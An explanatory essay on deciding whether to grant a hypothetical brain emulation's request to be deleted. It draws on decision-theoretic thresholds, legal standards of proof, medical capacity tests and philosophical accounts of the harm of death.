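# Weighing the two possible errors when a brain emulation asks to be deleted

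## What is being decided when an emulation asks to be deleted?

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. The donor is the person whose brain is scanned. Nobody has built an emulation of a human, and possibly nobody can. If someone does, the emulation might remember the donor's life, talk as the donor talked, say that it is suffering, and ask its operators to delete it. The operators could then err by ending someone who should have gone on, or by prolonging severe suffering that should have ended. Few authors have written about this exact decision, so most of the tools for analysing it come from decision theory, medical ethics and the law on assisted death.

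### Scanning, running, pausing, deleting

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, described the basic method in a publisher's press release, Cision's *Can software suffer* (2014), as scanning a particular brain's structure in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running it. Unlike a chatbot trained to imitate what the donor said, an emulation copies the donor's neurons and the connections between them, and its speech is supposed to result from running that copy.

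The builders would not need to understand the whole brain to emulate it. In *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders*, Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023) list the technical assumptions behind the idea, including that it is enough to understand the brain's parts and how they interact. A team could therefore run a working emulation without knowing why it was miserable.

Scanning would probably destroy the donor's brain, so there may be no living donor to consult when the emulation asks to be deleted. Sandberg, in an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, compared the scanning procedure to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of "success".

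While an emulation runs, the computer keeps updating its state, which is a record of what every simulated neuron and connection is doing. A pause stops the updates but keeps the record, so the emulation can later resume from the same instant. Deletion, which is what the emulation is asking for, also destroys every stored copy of the record, so the emulation can never run again. Switching off one machine is not deletion if a backup exists elsewhere. Sandberg described that case to Live Science as a partial death, in which the emulation is restored from its backup without the memories formed since.

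### The technology in late 2026

The most advanced work is on flies. On 8 March 2026, Andregg announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company Eon Systems had connected a simulated fly brain to a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". Two days later the company published a longer and more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million connections, taken from a wiring diagram of a real fly. The model neurons are very simple. Each one adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away, and fires when enough has built up. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to groom off simulated dust, and eats.

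Two of the limits that Eon Systems lists are relevant to a suffering human emulation. The model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger and arousal, and human mood depends in good part on these. The model brain also sends only a few coarse signals (turn, speed up, groom), and separate controllers trained to mimic real flies move the legs. If a human emulation spoke through a similar trained layer, one would have to ask how much of a sentence like "please delete me" came from the emulated brain and how much from the layer.

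Emulating a human brain is still a long way off. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) presented a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map to date. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and nobody has yet recorded the whole brain of any organism at the level of single neurons (*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), who wrote that report, put the number of people working directly on brain emulation at fewer than 500 worldwide in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* offers a guess that a human emulation is a few decades away.

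Some projects sound closer to brain emulation than they are. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November on a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The project's page, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), describes a predictive model trained on data from many subjects, collected with noninvasive scanners. The MRI scanner resolves detail at about a millimetre, and a cubic millimetre of human cortex holds tens of thousands of neurons. The team hopes its model will resolve finer detail than its scans. Even so, the model would have no donor and would not be a copy of any particular person.

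### Why the first ones might be unwell, and hard to understand

Sandberg told Live Science that early scans might be flawed, "leading to brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take ...". Krzanowski and Krzanowski name two sources of mental disorder in an emulation. The first is the brain being copied. Human brains are prone to disorder (they cite a figure of 21% of US adults with a mental illness in 2020), and a faithful copy would be too. The second is the construction of the emulation, since anything people build has flaws, and some of these flaws might amount to mental illness.

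The second source makes a request for deletion hard to interpret, because different faults could lead an emulation to say the same words. Suppose a scan has blurred some connections. If the damage affects only the circuits that produce pain, the emulation may be in agony and reasoning well about it. If the damage reaches the circuits that weigh up the future, the agony may be just as real while the conviction that nothing will ever help is a symptom. Or the damage may lie between feeling and speech, so that the emulation reports distress it does not have. Comparing the emulation with records of the donor would help somewhat, because a large difference points to a fault, but the builders could not tell from the difference alone which kind of fault they had.

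In an invented case, a donor dying of cancer agrees to a scan that destroys the brain. The emulation is one of the first to run. It remembers the donor's life, recognises the donor's sister, and does about as well as the donor did on tests of memory and reasoning. From the first hour it reports constant, severe distress, unlike anything it remembers from the donor's life. The engineers cannot find the cause. After six weeks it asks them to delete it, and it asks again every day. It cannot delete itself because the builders control the machines and the backups.

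The builders also have a stake in the decision. Carboncopies, a foundation that works towards emulation, lists among the field's ethical issues the "discarding" of imperfect emulations while developers select the best model. A team that wants to clear away a failed version has a reason to believe its request to be deleted, while a team that has spent ten years and a fortune on its only working emulation has a reason to doubt such a request.

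### The two errors

Whoever decides in the invented case can grant or refuse the request, which may or may not be sound. A sound request is right to grant because it expresses what the emulation would want on reflection and going on would be worse for the emulation than ending. The table below applies ordinary decision theory to the case.

| | The request is sound | The request is not sound |
|---|---|---|
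| **Grant it** (delete) | The suffering ends, as it should | Mistaken deletion (cost L): someone who should have gone on is gone |
| **Refuse it** (keep running) | Mistaken refusal (cost S): severe suffering goes on | The emulation goes on, as it should |

L and S each measure how much worse the outcome of the wrong choice is than the outcome of the right choice in the same column. In the bottom right-hand cell, an emulation whose request is unsound may still be suffering badly, perhaps for months until someone finds the fault. L is then what the emulation loses by deletion minus the suffering that deletion spares it. The size of L relative to S determines how likely it must be that a request is sound for granting it to be the better choice.

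A pause does not fit neatly into the table, because it refuses deletion but also stops the suffering if the emulation feels nothing while paused. It may avoid the problem for a time, but a pause that nobody ever ends gives the emulation no more life than deletion would. Sandberg raised this difficulty in a talk covered in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain*, asking when we should pull the plug on an emulation whose existence is not worth experiencing, or whether we would "store it indefinitely."

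### When the wish and the welfare come apart

Existing law gives some reason to keep both parts of the definition of a sound request. Black (2021), in *Novel beings and assisted nonexistence*, asks how the laws on assisted death would fit beings that are not human but can reason, have some conception of a good life, and can fare well or badly. Black's examples are artificial general intelligences, products of synthetic biology and radically enhanced humans. Black singles out beings that have no access to their own "kill switch", like the emulation in the invented case.

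Dutch law, as Black describes it, requires a voluntary and carefully considered request, unbearable suffering with no prospect of improvement, and no reasonable alternative to death. Oregon also requires a capable, voluntary and informed decision, but instead of unbearable suffering it requires a terminal illness likely to kill within six months. An emulation that can run indefinitely would never meet that condition, however bad its distress. Black argues more generally that present laws may exclude some novel beings or fail to track what matters to them. The Dutch test comes much closer to what "sound" means here, but Dutch courts accept mental suffering only if there is a medically recognisable condition behind it, and a court might not recognise a scanning error as one.

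Because both parts must hold, a request is less likely to be sound than it may first appear. Suppose, for illustration, that the decision-maker is 90% sure that the emulation would still want deletion on reflection, and 80% sure that, if so, going on would be worse for it than ending. The probability that the request is sound, written p, is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. In the invented case, more extreme reported distress makes it more likely that going on is bad for the emulation, but perhaps also more likely that the distress has impaired its judgement. Stronger evidence of suffering could therefore leave p roughly unchanged.

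Either part can hold without the other. In the first case, an emulation has thought hard, understands its situation and still wants to end, although the engineers have good grounds to expect a repair next month and good years after it. Under the definition, its request is not sound, and granting it would be a mistaken deletion. Someone who believes that a competent person's wish settles the matter can reasonably object, because the definition assumes that it does not. The definition can still give the wish some weight. Overriding a considered wish is itself bad for the emulation, which makes refusal less attractive and reduces L.

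The opposite case seems to me the harder one to dismiss.

An emulation might be so damaged that it cannot form a considered wish. It might repeat "delete me" as it repeats other phrases, while everything the engineers can measure points to severe distress that they cannot cure. This request is not sound either, because it does not express a reflective wish. Deletion might still be right, but only the emulation's welfare could justify it, as when a family and doctors decide for a patient who cannot. Gizmodo also quotes Sandberg as saying that emulations may have rights yet be unable to express their wishes.

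### Sandberg's counterpart rule

Sandberg (2014), *Ethics of brain emulations*, also proposes that if ethics forbids us from "pulling the plug" on a counterpart biological human, it forbids us from doing the same to the emulation (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). Sandberg pairs this rule with advice to treat an emulation as though it could have the same mental properties as the original.

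As worded, Sandberg's rule extends prohibitions from humans to emulations, but not permissions. Applying it also requires choosing a human counterpart, and people will disagree about who that is. For the invented case, the obvious candidate is a clear-headed human in constant, severe and unexplained distress who asks to die. A doctor in Oregon could not lawfully help that person die, while a Dutch doctor might be able to. The rule is about ethics rather than law, but the difference between the two laws suggests how little people agree on the human case, which is supposed to guide the emulation's.

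For humans, "pulling the plug" usually means withdrawing life support, which many countries allow when a capable patient asks for it, including some that forbid euthanasia. An emulation always depends on a machine that somebody else keeps running, so cutting the power resembles switching off a ventilator. Erasing the backups is more like giving a lethal injection. Deletion involves both, so the rule could give a lenient or a strict answer depending on which part is compared with the human case.

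Sandberg himself writes in the BioEdge passage that the rule might leave us with a large number of emulation "patients" that need significant resources, add nothing to the technology and have no realistic chance of a "cure". Storing them would take fewer resources than running them, but Live Science reports that he was unsure whether scientists may store damaged emulations while they try to make a better version.

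In that passage, he worries mostly about resources. For emulations like the one in the invented case, the greater harm would be to the patients. If the rule forbade deletion for a hundred of them and the operators kept them all running, none would be deleted by mistake, but every sound request would be mistakenly refused.

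## How sure must one be before granting the request?

Refusing every request for deletion would mean that no amount of evidence is ever enough. But a request alone is not enough to justify deletion, because a badly damaged emulation can ask to be deleted as easily as a clear-headed one. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, offers a short way to find the level of confidence at which granting the request becomes the better choice.

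### Deriving the threshold

If p is the probability that the request is sound, granting it has a probability of 1 − p of being a mistaken deletion, which does harm L. The expected harm of granting (the harm multiplied by its probability) is therefore (1 − p)L. Refusing is a mistake only if the request is sound, and does harm S in that case, so the expected harm of refusing is pS.

Granting is the better choice when its expected cost is lower:

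(1 − p)L < pS

Adding pL to both sides gives L < p(L + S), and dividing by L + S gives

p > L/(L + S)

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of L to S, so nobody has to measure how bad either error is in absolute units. The rule is sometimes easier to use with odds, where a probability of 0.9 becomes 9 to 1. Granting the request is better when the odds that it is sound exceed L/S.

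| How the costs compare | Threshold for p | The same in odds |
|---|---|---|
| S is nine times L | 0.10 | 1 to 9 |
| S is twice L | 0.33 | 1 to 2 |
| L and S are equal | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| L is twice S | 0.67 | 2 to 1 |
| L is nine times S | 0.90 | 9 to 1 |
| L is 99 times S | 0.99 | 99 to 1 |

One can also start from p and work out how bad a mistaken deletion can be before refusing is better. In the earlier illustration, p was 0.72 (90% × 80%), so granting is better only if a mistaken deletion is less than about 2.6 times as bad as a mistaken refusal.

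### Keeping costs and probabilities apart

The permanence of deletion may be a good reason to raise L, which raises the threshold, but it is not evidence about whether the emulation means what it says. An engineer who argued that the emulation must not really mean it because deletion is permanent would be mixing up these two inputs. Someone can also mix them up in the opposite direction, by being so appalled by the reported agony that they stop asking whether the report is accurate.

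The reason for a refusal affects what the team should do next. If the team refuses because p is low, it should look for the fault that produced the request. If p is 0.85 and the threshold is 0.9, the team is refusing a request it thinks is very probably sound. It should tell the emulation this and look hard for evidence that would raise p to the threshold.

Some facts should count toward both inputs because they affect each one separately. News that a repair is likely next month lowers p, because going on is then less likely to be worse than ending. It also raises L, because a mistaken deletion would destroy more good life.

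### How an assessment changes p

Suppose the decision-maker in the invented case puts p at 0.3 before anyone assesses the emulation, perhaps because the engineers expect most early scans to be flawed. The assessment is a set of interviews and tests, which a request either passes or fails. 90% of sound requests pass, but so do 20% of unsound ones.

Of 1,000 requests like this one, about 300 would be sound, and 270 of those would pass. Of the 700 unsound requests, 140 would also pass. So 270 of the 410 requests that pass, or 66%, would be sound. A pass therefore raises p from 0.3 to 0.66, which would be enough if the two errors were equally bad but far from enough if L were nine times S.

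The quicker method uses the likelihood ratio, which Kaplow (2024) describes as the strength of information in supporting one hypothesis over another. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.2, or 4.5. A prior of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7, and a pass multiplies those odds by 4.5, to about 1.9 to 1. A second, independent pass raises them to about 8.7 to 1, which puts p at 0.897. If L is nine times S, this is just below the threshold, and the emulation needs a third pass. A fail changes the odds by a larger factor than a pass does. Only 10% of sound requests fail, against 80% of unsound ones, so a fail divides the odds by eight and takes p from 0.3 to about 0.05.

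Those error rates are made up, but they are close to what a good test achieves with human patients. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* (Sessums and Zembrzuska, 2011) reviewed 43 studies of tests for decisional capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice. It rated the Aid to Capacity Evaluation best. A favourable result on that test multiplies the odds that the patient has capacity by about 4.8, and an unfavourable one divides them by 8.5. These estimates are imprecise, and the 4.8 could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 9.

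Doctors working from their own judgement recognised incapacity in only 42% of the patients who had it. The pooled figures imply that a doctor's impression that a patient is capable multiplies the odds by only about 1.6, which would raise p from 0.3 to 0.41. So an engineer's remark that the emulation "seems perfectly lucid" should count for little.

The real position would be worse for emulations, because capacity is only part of what makes a request sound and because nobody would know the test's error rates. Kupsch, Gather and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of decisional capacity*, found 23 instruments for testing capacity to consent to treatment. None of those they examined in detail suited requests for assisted suicide without adjustment, mainly because the questions assume a patient with an illness who is choosing among treatments. There is no agreed gold standard, so developers often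 check a new instrument against expert opinion or an older instrument, and the first people to assess an emulation would have neither. If they believed that their test passed 20% of unsound requests when it really passed 60%, they would put p at 0.66 after a pass when it should be 0.39.

### Why asking again adds so little

The step from 0.66 to 0.90 assumed that the two assessments were independent. This means an unsound request that passed the first was no more likely than other unsound requests to pass the second, and the same held for sound requests. Two assessments of the same faulty system will rarely be independent.

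Suppose the scan blurred the circuits that weigh up the future, so that the emulation talks sensibly about everything except its own prospects. It passes Monday's interview because the questions did not test for this damage, and it passes a similar interview on Tuesday for the same reason. If 80% of the unsound requests that passed once would pass again, against 95% of the sound ones, the second pass multiplies the odds that the request is sound by only about 1.2, and p rises from 0.66 to 0.70 rather than to 0.90.

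Software makes the problem more extreme. The builders could interview the emulation a thousand times, but if they restored it from the same saved state and asked the same questions each time, they would get the same answers unless the program included some randomness. Identical answers would add no evidence beyond the first interview. A thousand copies that all asked for deletion would also be poor corroboration, because every copy comes from one scan and shares its defects. The emulation in the invented case has asked every day since its first request, which helps rule out a passing mood or a temporary malfunction but not a permanent fault.

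Better evidence comes from methods that would go wrong for different reasons. The builders could reprocess the raw scan with separately written software and see whether the resulting emulation made the same request. They could also compare the emulation's simulated activity with recordings from the donor's brain, if any exist. A new interviewer would remove the first one's quirks, but any errors in the scan would remain, and interviewers can share errors too. Kupsch and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians' moral values may influence their judgements of capacity, and they describe a Swiss form, the U-Doc, that reminds assessors to examine their own values and conflicts of interest. Two teams employed by a company that wants to keep its only working emulation may well share a bias towards keeping it.

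All this could limit how high p can rise. If every feasible assessment shares the same blind spot, p may stall near 0.7 no matter how many assessments the builders run.

### Standards of proof

Courts also have to act on uncertain facts. Their version of the threshold is the standard of proof, which sets how confident a judge or jury must be before finding against someone. The best-known statement about it is William Blackstone's, from 1769, that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Is it Better that Ten Guilty Persons Go Free* (Halvorsen, 2004) is one of many attempts to interpret it. If Blackstone's statement means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

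John Kaplan set out the decision-theoretic account in a 1968 law review article. MIT OpenCourseWare's summary, *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, explains why jurors may reasonably do more than try to get at the truth. If they think one kind of error is worse than the other, they may accept more of the lesser error to avoid the worse one. Kaplan's rule is to convict when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is how bad it is to acquit a guilty person and Di is how bad it is to convict an innocent one. With S for Dg and L for Di, this threshold is L/(L + S).

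Kaplan's argument soon reached the U.S. Supreme Court. *In re Winship* (1970) concerned a 12-year-old accused of stealing $112 from a pocketbook. The trial judge admitted to being convinced on the balance of the evidence but not beyond a reasonable doubt, so the choice of standard decided whether the child could be confined for up to six years. The Court required proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Justice Harlan agreed and, citing Kaplan, wrote that the choice of standard should reflect how bad each of the two errors is compared with the other.

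A threshold does not, however, fix how many errors of each kind occur. Michael DeKay makes this point about Blackstone in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996). Jurors who convict only when at least 91% certain will not necessarily acquit ten guilty people for each innocent person they convict. The actual ratio depends on how well they can tell the two apart and on how many defendants are guilty to begin with. The same holds for requests for deletion. Keep the threshold at 0.9, give each emulation the single assessment described above, and change only the share of requests that are sound:

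| Sound requests per 1,000 | What a threshold of 0.9 leads to | Mistaken refusals | Mistaken deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Refuse all, since even a pass gives only 0.66 | 300 | 0 |
| 900 | Grant those that pass | 90 | 20 |
| 990 | Grant all, since even a fail leaves p at 0.93 | 0 | 10 |

An oversight body that counted errors, saw more mistaken deletions than mistaken refusals, and concluded that the builders had been reckless could be wrong.

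DeKay also considers whether the formula still holds when the harm of each error depends on p. For example, deleting an emulation on flimsy evidence seems a worse wrong than deleting it when nearly certain. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe worried that such a link might produce more than one threshold. DeKay shows that there is still only one if the harms change linearly with p, and that if both change at the same rate, the usual formula holds with each harm set at its maximum.

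The other case is more troubling. Kaplan noticed that a jury might think convicting a defendant better than acquitting even if the defendant were innocent. There is then no threshold, because the jury would prefer conviction however likely or unlikely guilt is. The same problem arises with an unsound request from an emulation that is in incurable distress and too damaged to form a considered wish. If deletion would still be better for it than going on, L is negative and the formula favours deletion whatever p is. Anyone alarmed by this can hold that ending someone without their considered consent is a serious wrong in itself and add that wrong to L, but they would then have to say how much suffering it outweighs.

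### When both errors fall on one person

In a criminal trial the two errors mostly harm different people. The U.S. Supreme Court considered a case closer to the emulation's in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a mental hospital. He conceded that he was ill but disputed that he was dangerous. The Court had to decide how strong the state's proof must be.

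The Court explained that a standard of proof distributes the risk of error between the parties. In an ordinary dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally, so the claimant need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, society bears almost all of the risk. For commitment, the Court chose a middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, but did not attach a number to it. It rejected the more-likely-than-not standard because a wrongful commitment could hurt the individual far more than a wrongful release could hurt the state.

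The Court's reasons for stopping short of the criminal standard are the most useful part of the decision for the emulation. It said that releasing someone who is seriously ill and needs treatment does not help that person. It added that psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and many people who desperately need care would go without it. Both points count against a very high threshold for deletion. Such a threshold protects the emulation from a mistaken deletion, but the same emulation suffers if a refusal is mistaken. And if p cannot rise above 0.7, a threshold of 0.9 means that every request is refused.

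The Court's remaining reason supports the opposite conclusion here. Doctors, family and friends can notice a wrongful commitment and correct it. Nobody can undo a mistaken deletion, though the builders can always reconsider a refusal. This contrast mattered greatly in the Court's later decision on life support, *Cruzan* (1990).

It is also unclear which side of the emulation's case corresponds to the state in *Addington*. If deletion is the drastic step, whoever favours it should carry the burden of proof. But in *Addington* the state carried the burden, and it wanted to confine a man against his stated wishes. Builders who keep an emulation running after it has asked them to stop are doing something similar, so on that reading they would have to prove that the request is unsound.

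Blackstone's ratio does not settle the matter either. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2015) argues that the principle became prominent largely because death was then the only penalty for many crimes, and that it has no compelling justification today. Deletion is more like execution than like a modern prison sentence, but two differences weaken the historical case for caution. The emulation has asked to be deleted, and refusing may leave it in agony, whereas guilty people who escaped conviction did not suffer for lack of one.

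DeKay quotes the Supreme Court's view, in *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), that courts must set a standard of proof in advance for a whole class of cases and not adjust it case by case. That seems wise for emulations too, because the company that built them has a stake in the outcome and could reach whatever answer it wanted if it estimated L afresh for each one.

### Does a graver choice call for a more capable chooser?

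Medicine also sets a higher standard for grave choices, but often applies it to whether the patient is fit to choose. James Drane proposed in 1984 that the test of capacity should be stricter when a patient's decision is more dangerous. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock developed the idea in *Deciding for Others* (1989). On this view, a patient may need only modest understanding to accept a safe and effective treatment, but much more to refuse it if refusal means death. An emulation that asks to be deleted would therefore face the strictest test.

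In *Difficult Capacity Cases*, a study based on interviews in three jurisdictions, several psychiatrists described adjusting the threshold for capacity to the risk of the decision, and one called this a "sliding scale". In one case, an assessor had found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a therapist explained that some foods carried less risk of choking than the staff had thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

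Critics find this odd, since a lower risk of choking does not improve anyone's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. The student is no better or worse at it when a place at chef school depends on the result. Demanding more skill when failure would do more harm protects people, but has little to do with measuring their ability. The encyclopedia also gives Buchanan and Brock's reply that capacity tests were always partly meant to protect patients. If people cared only about free choice, they would honour every decision a patient could express and never test capacity. They test it to balance freedom against welfare, and welfare counts for more when more of it is at stake.

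Mark Wicclair raised the best-known objection to a risk-based test of competence in 1991. Under such a test, a patient could be competent to accept a treatment but incompetent to refuse it. Suppose the engineers offer the emulation an experimental repair. If it accepts, it faces a lenient test and passes. If it refuses and asks again to be deleted, it faces a strict test and fails. Its understanding of its situation is the same in both cases, so its answer determines whether it is judged competent. Culver and Gert, in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (1990), reject this asymmetry and hold that anyone competent to consent to a treatment is also competent to refuse it in the same circumstances.

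In reply, Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry as a consequence of their view, and Brock later argued that accepting and refusing are separate decisions that call for different reasoning. Wilks, in *The Debate over Risk-related Standards of Competence* (1997), argues that the asymmetry is not a real problem for the view. Roberts goes further in *Autonomy, Competence and Non-interference* (2018) and defends a risk-sensitive test as the right way to decide who has authority over their own care.

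The most helpful reply, Den Hartogh's *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (2015), accepts half of the objection. It points out that we find someone competent in order to give them authority over a choice, and that authority covering only one answer is not authority over the choice. So Wicclair is right that nobody can be competent to say yes and incompetent to say no. But a choice that includes a dangerous option may still require more ability than one that does not, whichever option the person prefers. An emulation might be competent to choose between a repair and a slower running speed, but not competent to do so once deletion is added as a third option.

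If the emulation is not competent to make a choice that includes deletion, its agreement to go on carries no authority either. So if it failed the test, somebody else would have to decide whether to keep it running, rather than doing so by default, and would have to weigh its suffering too.

### Counting the costs once

Wicclair and several other critics accept a milder principle. When the stakes are high, assessors should want stronger evidence that the person has the ordinary amount of ability, but should not require more ability than usual. The threshold fits this principle exactly. The emulation's abilities do not depend on the stakes, p expresses how sure the decision-maker is about the request, and L and S determine how sure the decision-maker must be to grant it.

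We can account for one error being worse than the other either in the test of capacity or in the decision that follows it, as long as we do so only once. Den Hartogh warns that people tend to adopt a risk-based test of capacity but keep thinking in two steps, first judging competence and then asking whether to respect the choice. The risk-based test already includes every consideration that the second step was supposed to weigh.

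Suppose that L is nine times S, and that everyone agrees the emulation would be better off ended, so only its capacity is in doubt. Deletion should then require odds of capacity of at least 9 to 1. Now suppose the builders split the decision between two groups. A panel of assessors, aware of how grave deletion is, certifies the emulation as capable only if the odds reach 9 to 1. The certificate goes to a committee that doesn't know about this stricter test and takes "capable" to mean "more likely than not". Because a mistaken deletion is nine times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the committee asks for further evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by nine. An emulation that only just satisfied the panel now needs odds of 81 to 1, or a p of about 0.988. Neither group believes that L is 81 times S, but together they act as though it were.

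This harms emulations whose requests fall between the two thresholds. At a p of 0.95, with S set at 1 and L at 9, refusing has an expected loss of 0.95 and granting 0.45, but a committee that counts caution twice refuses anyway. Caution can enter a third time if the assessors also lower their estimate of p to be safe, and the committee would not be able to see any of this.

Den Hartogh proposes that we stop asking whether someone is competent, yes or no, and openly weigh ability, risk and other considerations instead. For the emulation, assessors would report its abilities and how confident they are, without regard to the stakes, and a decision-maker would then apply the threshold L/(L + S) once. A finding of competence normally obliges doctors to respect the patient's choice, but open weighing gives the emulation no such binding verdict, so the builders could always find another reason to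 refuse. An emulation that cannot leave and does not control its own backups has reason to want a firmer guarantee. The builders could provide one by fixing the threshold beforehand and giving the final decision to someone with no stake in the outcome.

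## How do the two errors compare in size?

Setting a threshold in advance requires estimating how bad a mistaken deletion is compared with a mistaken refusal. Nobody has measured either harm for an emulation. But philosophers have long argued about what makes death bad, and health economists have asked thousands of people how bad an illness must be before they would rather be dead. Their work gives a rough idea of the ratio of L to S and of what could change it.

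Health economists usually give a year in full health a value of 1 and being dead a value of 0. A year worse than being dead has a negative value. The same scale works for both errors.

### What a mistaken deletion takes away

Nagel's *Death* (1970) is the classic statement of the deprivation account. Nagel argues that if death is bad for the person who dies, it is bad because it deprives them of the good life they would otherwise have had, since being dead is not itself unpleasant. He points out that almost anyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma now, then dying twenty years later without waking. Most people also do not think suspended animation would be a misfortune in itself if the sleeper woke up and lost no conscious life. Pausing an emulation should therefore do it little harm, provided that somebody later resumes it.

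On this account, L is the net value of the life that a mistaken deletion prevents. Suppose the engineers would have needed two years to find the fault, and the emulation would have lived those years at a value of −0.5 per year and eight more at 0.6 per year. Deletion deprives it of 4.8 and spares it 1, so L is 3.8.

Nagel also holds that experience is good in itself, so life can be worth living even when the bad in it outweighs the good. That would raise L and lower S, because even a miserable emulation would gain something from continuing to exist. Nagel allows that enough suffering can perhaps outweigh this benefit.

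An emulation that is deleted could lose an enormous amount of life. Nagel compares Keats, who died at 25, with Tolstoy, who died at 82, and finds that Keats clearly lost more. But he is unsure whether it is a misfortune to miss something that nobody of one's kind could have had, since a mole is not unlucky to be blind. That doubt applies to a human who dies at 82 and misses a thousand-year life. It may not apply to an emulation, which might have lived that long if somebody had kept paying for the hardware.

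The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death harms the person who dies, because once it comes, nobody is left to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this perhaps the most influential case against the idea that death can be a harm. If Epicurus was right, a mistaken deletion does not harm the emulation, while a mistaken refusal still makes it suffer. The threshold for granting the request then falls to zero, so any chance that the request is sound is enough. Worse, his view implies that the operators could painlessly delete a happy emulation that had never asked, without harming it.

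Nagel replies that people can suffer misfortunes they never feel. A man whose friends betray him is unfortunate even if he never finds out. Nagel also imagines an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented infant. The injured man does not mind, but we pity him because of what he was and could still have been. If that pity makes sense, a loss can be real even though nobody is left to notice it. However, Nagel suspects that the deprivation account leaves out something about the prospect of permanent nothingness. Anyone who shares that suspicion will think L is larger than a sum of lost years.

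### How much a damaged emulation has at stake

In *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, McMahan argues that how much an individual loses by dying depends on both the amount of good life lost and how strongly the individual is connected to the later self who would have enjoyed it. These connections include memories, beliefs, desires and character, and they come in degrees. A fetus has almost none of them, so it has only a weak interest in the life ahead of it. If only the amount of good life lost mattered, the worst time to die would be just after beginning to exist, and a fetus would lose more than a teenager, which McMahan finds implausible.

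An emulation that remembers the donor's life and makes plans has about as much at stake as an adult human. But suppose a bad scan has left another emulation unable to form memories or hold an intention for more than a few minutes. Even if the engineers could repair it within ten years and it then had a good life, the repaired emulation would have little psychological connection to the damaged one. The damaged emulation therefore has a weaker interest in that future life, which makes L smaller.

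McMahan gives a reason to doubt that the same reasoning shrinks S. Suppose someone is about to erase all your memories, beliefs and character while your brain stays conscious, and will then torture what remains. It would still be rational to fear the torture.

McMahan's *Early Death and Later Suffering* sketches a view called the Asymmetric Interest Account, which includes this difference. On this view, weak connections reduce the reason to give an individual later benefits, but not the reason to prevent its later suffering. If L is 6 and S is 5 before any such reduction, the threshold is 0.55. If weak connections halve L and leave S unchanged, the threshold drops to 0.38. The badly damaged emulation would then need less evidence in favour of its request than the clear-headed one, although its request is also less likely to be sound.

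McMahan sees an obvious problem with the view. It seems to give us a reason to end the life of any fetus, because its future suffering counts and its future happiness does not. The proposed answer is that happiness can make up for suffering within a life even when it gives no reason to prolong that life. This protects an ordinary fetus, whose future will probably be mostly happy, but it would do little for an emulation in constant distress unless a repair is likely. McMahan concedes that the answer does not fully rescue the view.

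### Is killing wrong apart from the loss?

McMahan describes a person who can live only one more day and will spend it in bed. Killing this person takes away almost nothing, but it still seems seriously wrong. McMahan attributes this to the killer's failure to respect an autonomous person. If he is right, L can be large even when the emulation has little good life ahead of it.

The emulation has asked for deletion, though, and consent normally removes this kind of wrong. Whether a defective request does so depends on the defect. If the emulation understands its situation and has thought carefully but is mistaken about how its life would go, deleting it still respects its authority over its own life, and the error consists only of the good years it loses. If the wish came from damaged circuits, the request does not count as consent, just as a delirious patient's signature does not authorise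 surgery. L measures only how bad the outcome is, so it stays the same even if the builders had excellent evidence and deserve no blame.

An emulation too damaged to have ever formed a considered view is a harder case. McMahan bases the wrong of killing on the capacities of an autonomous person, which this emulation may lack. Wrongful deletion would then be worst for a capable emulation whose judgement was distorted by a temporary fault, and which would have been glad after a repair that its request had been refused.

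Nobody has a principled way to convert this wrong into years of life. Suppose the builders count it as equal to losing five years in full health. L rises from 6 to 11, and with S at 5 the threshold rises from 0.55 to 0.69. But keeping someone going against their considered wish also fails to respect their autonomy. If the builders count that as five years too, S becomes 10 and the threshold falls to 0.52. Respect for persons therefore supports caution about deletion only if killing someone without valid consent is a worse violation than forcing them to continue. Many people think it is, but they need to argue for it.

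### What if a copy survives?

An operator could stop the running emulation without deleting every copy, either by keeping an earlier save or by letting a second copy that branched off some time ago keep running. Sandberg described partial deaths like these to Live Science, and they seem less bad to him than ordinary death, which irreversibly stops someone's experience and identity.

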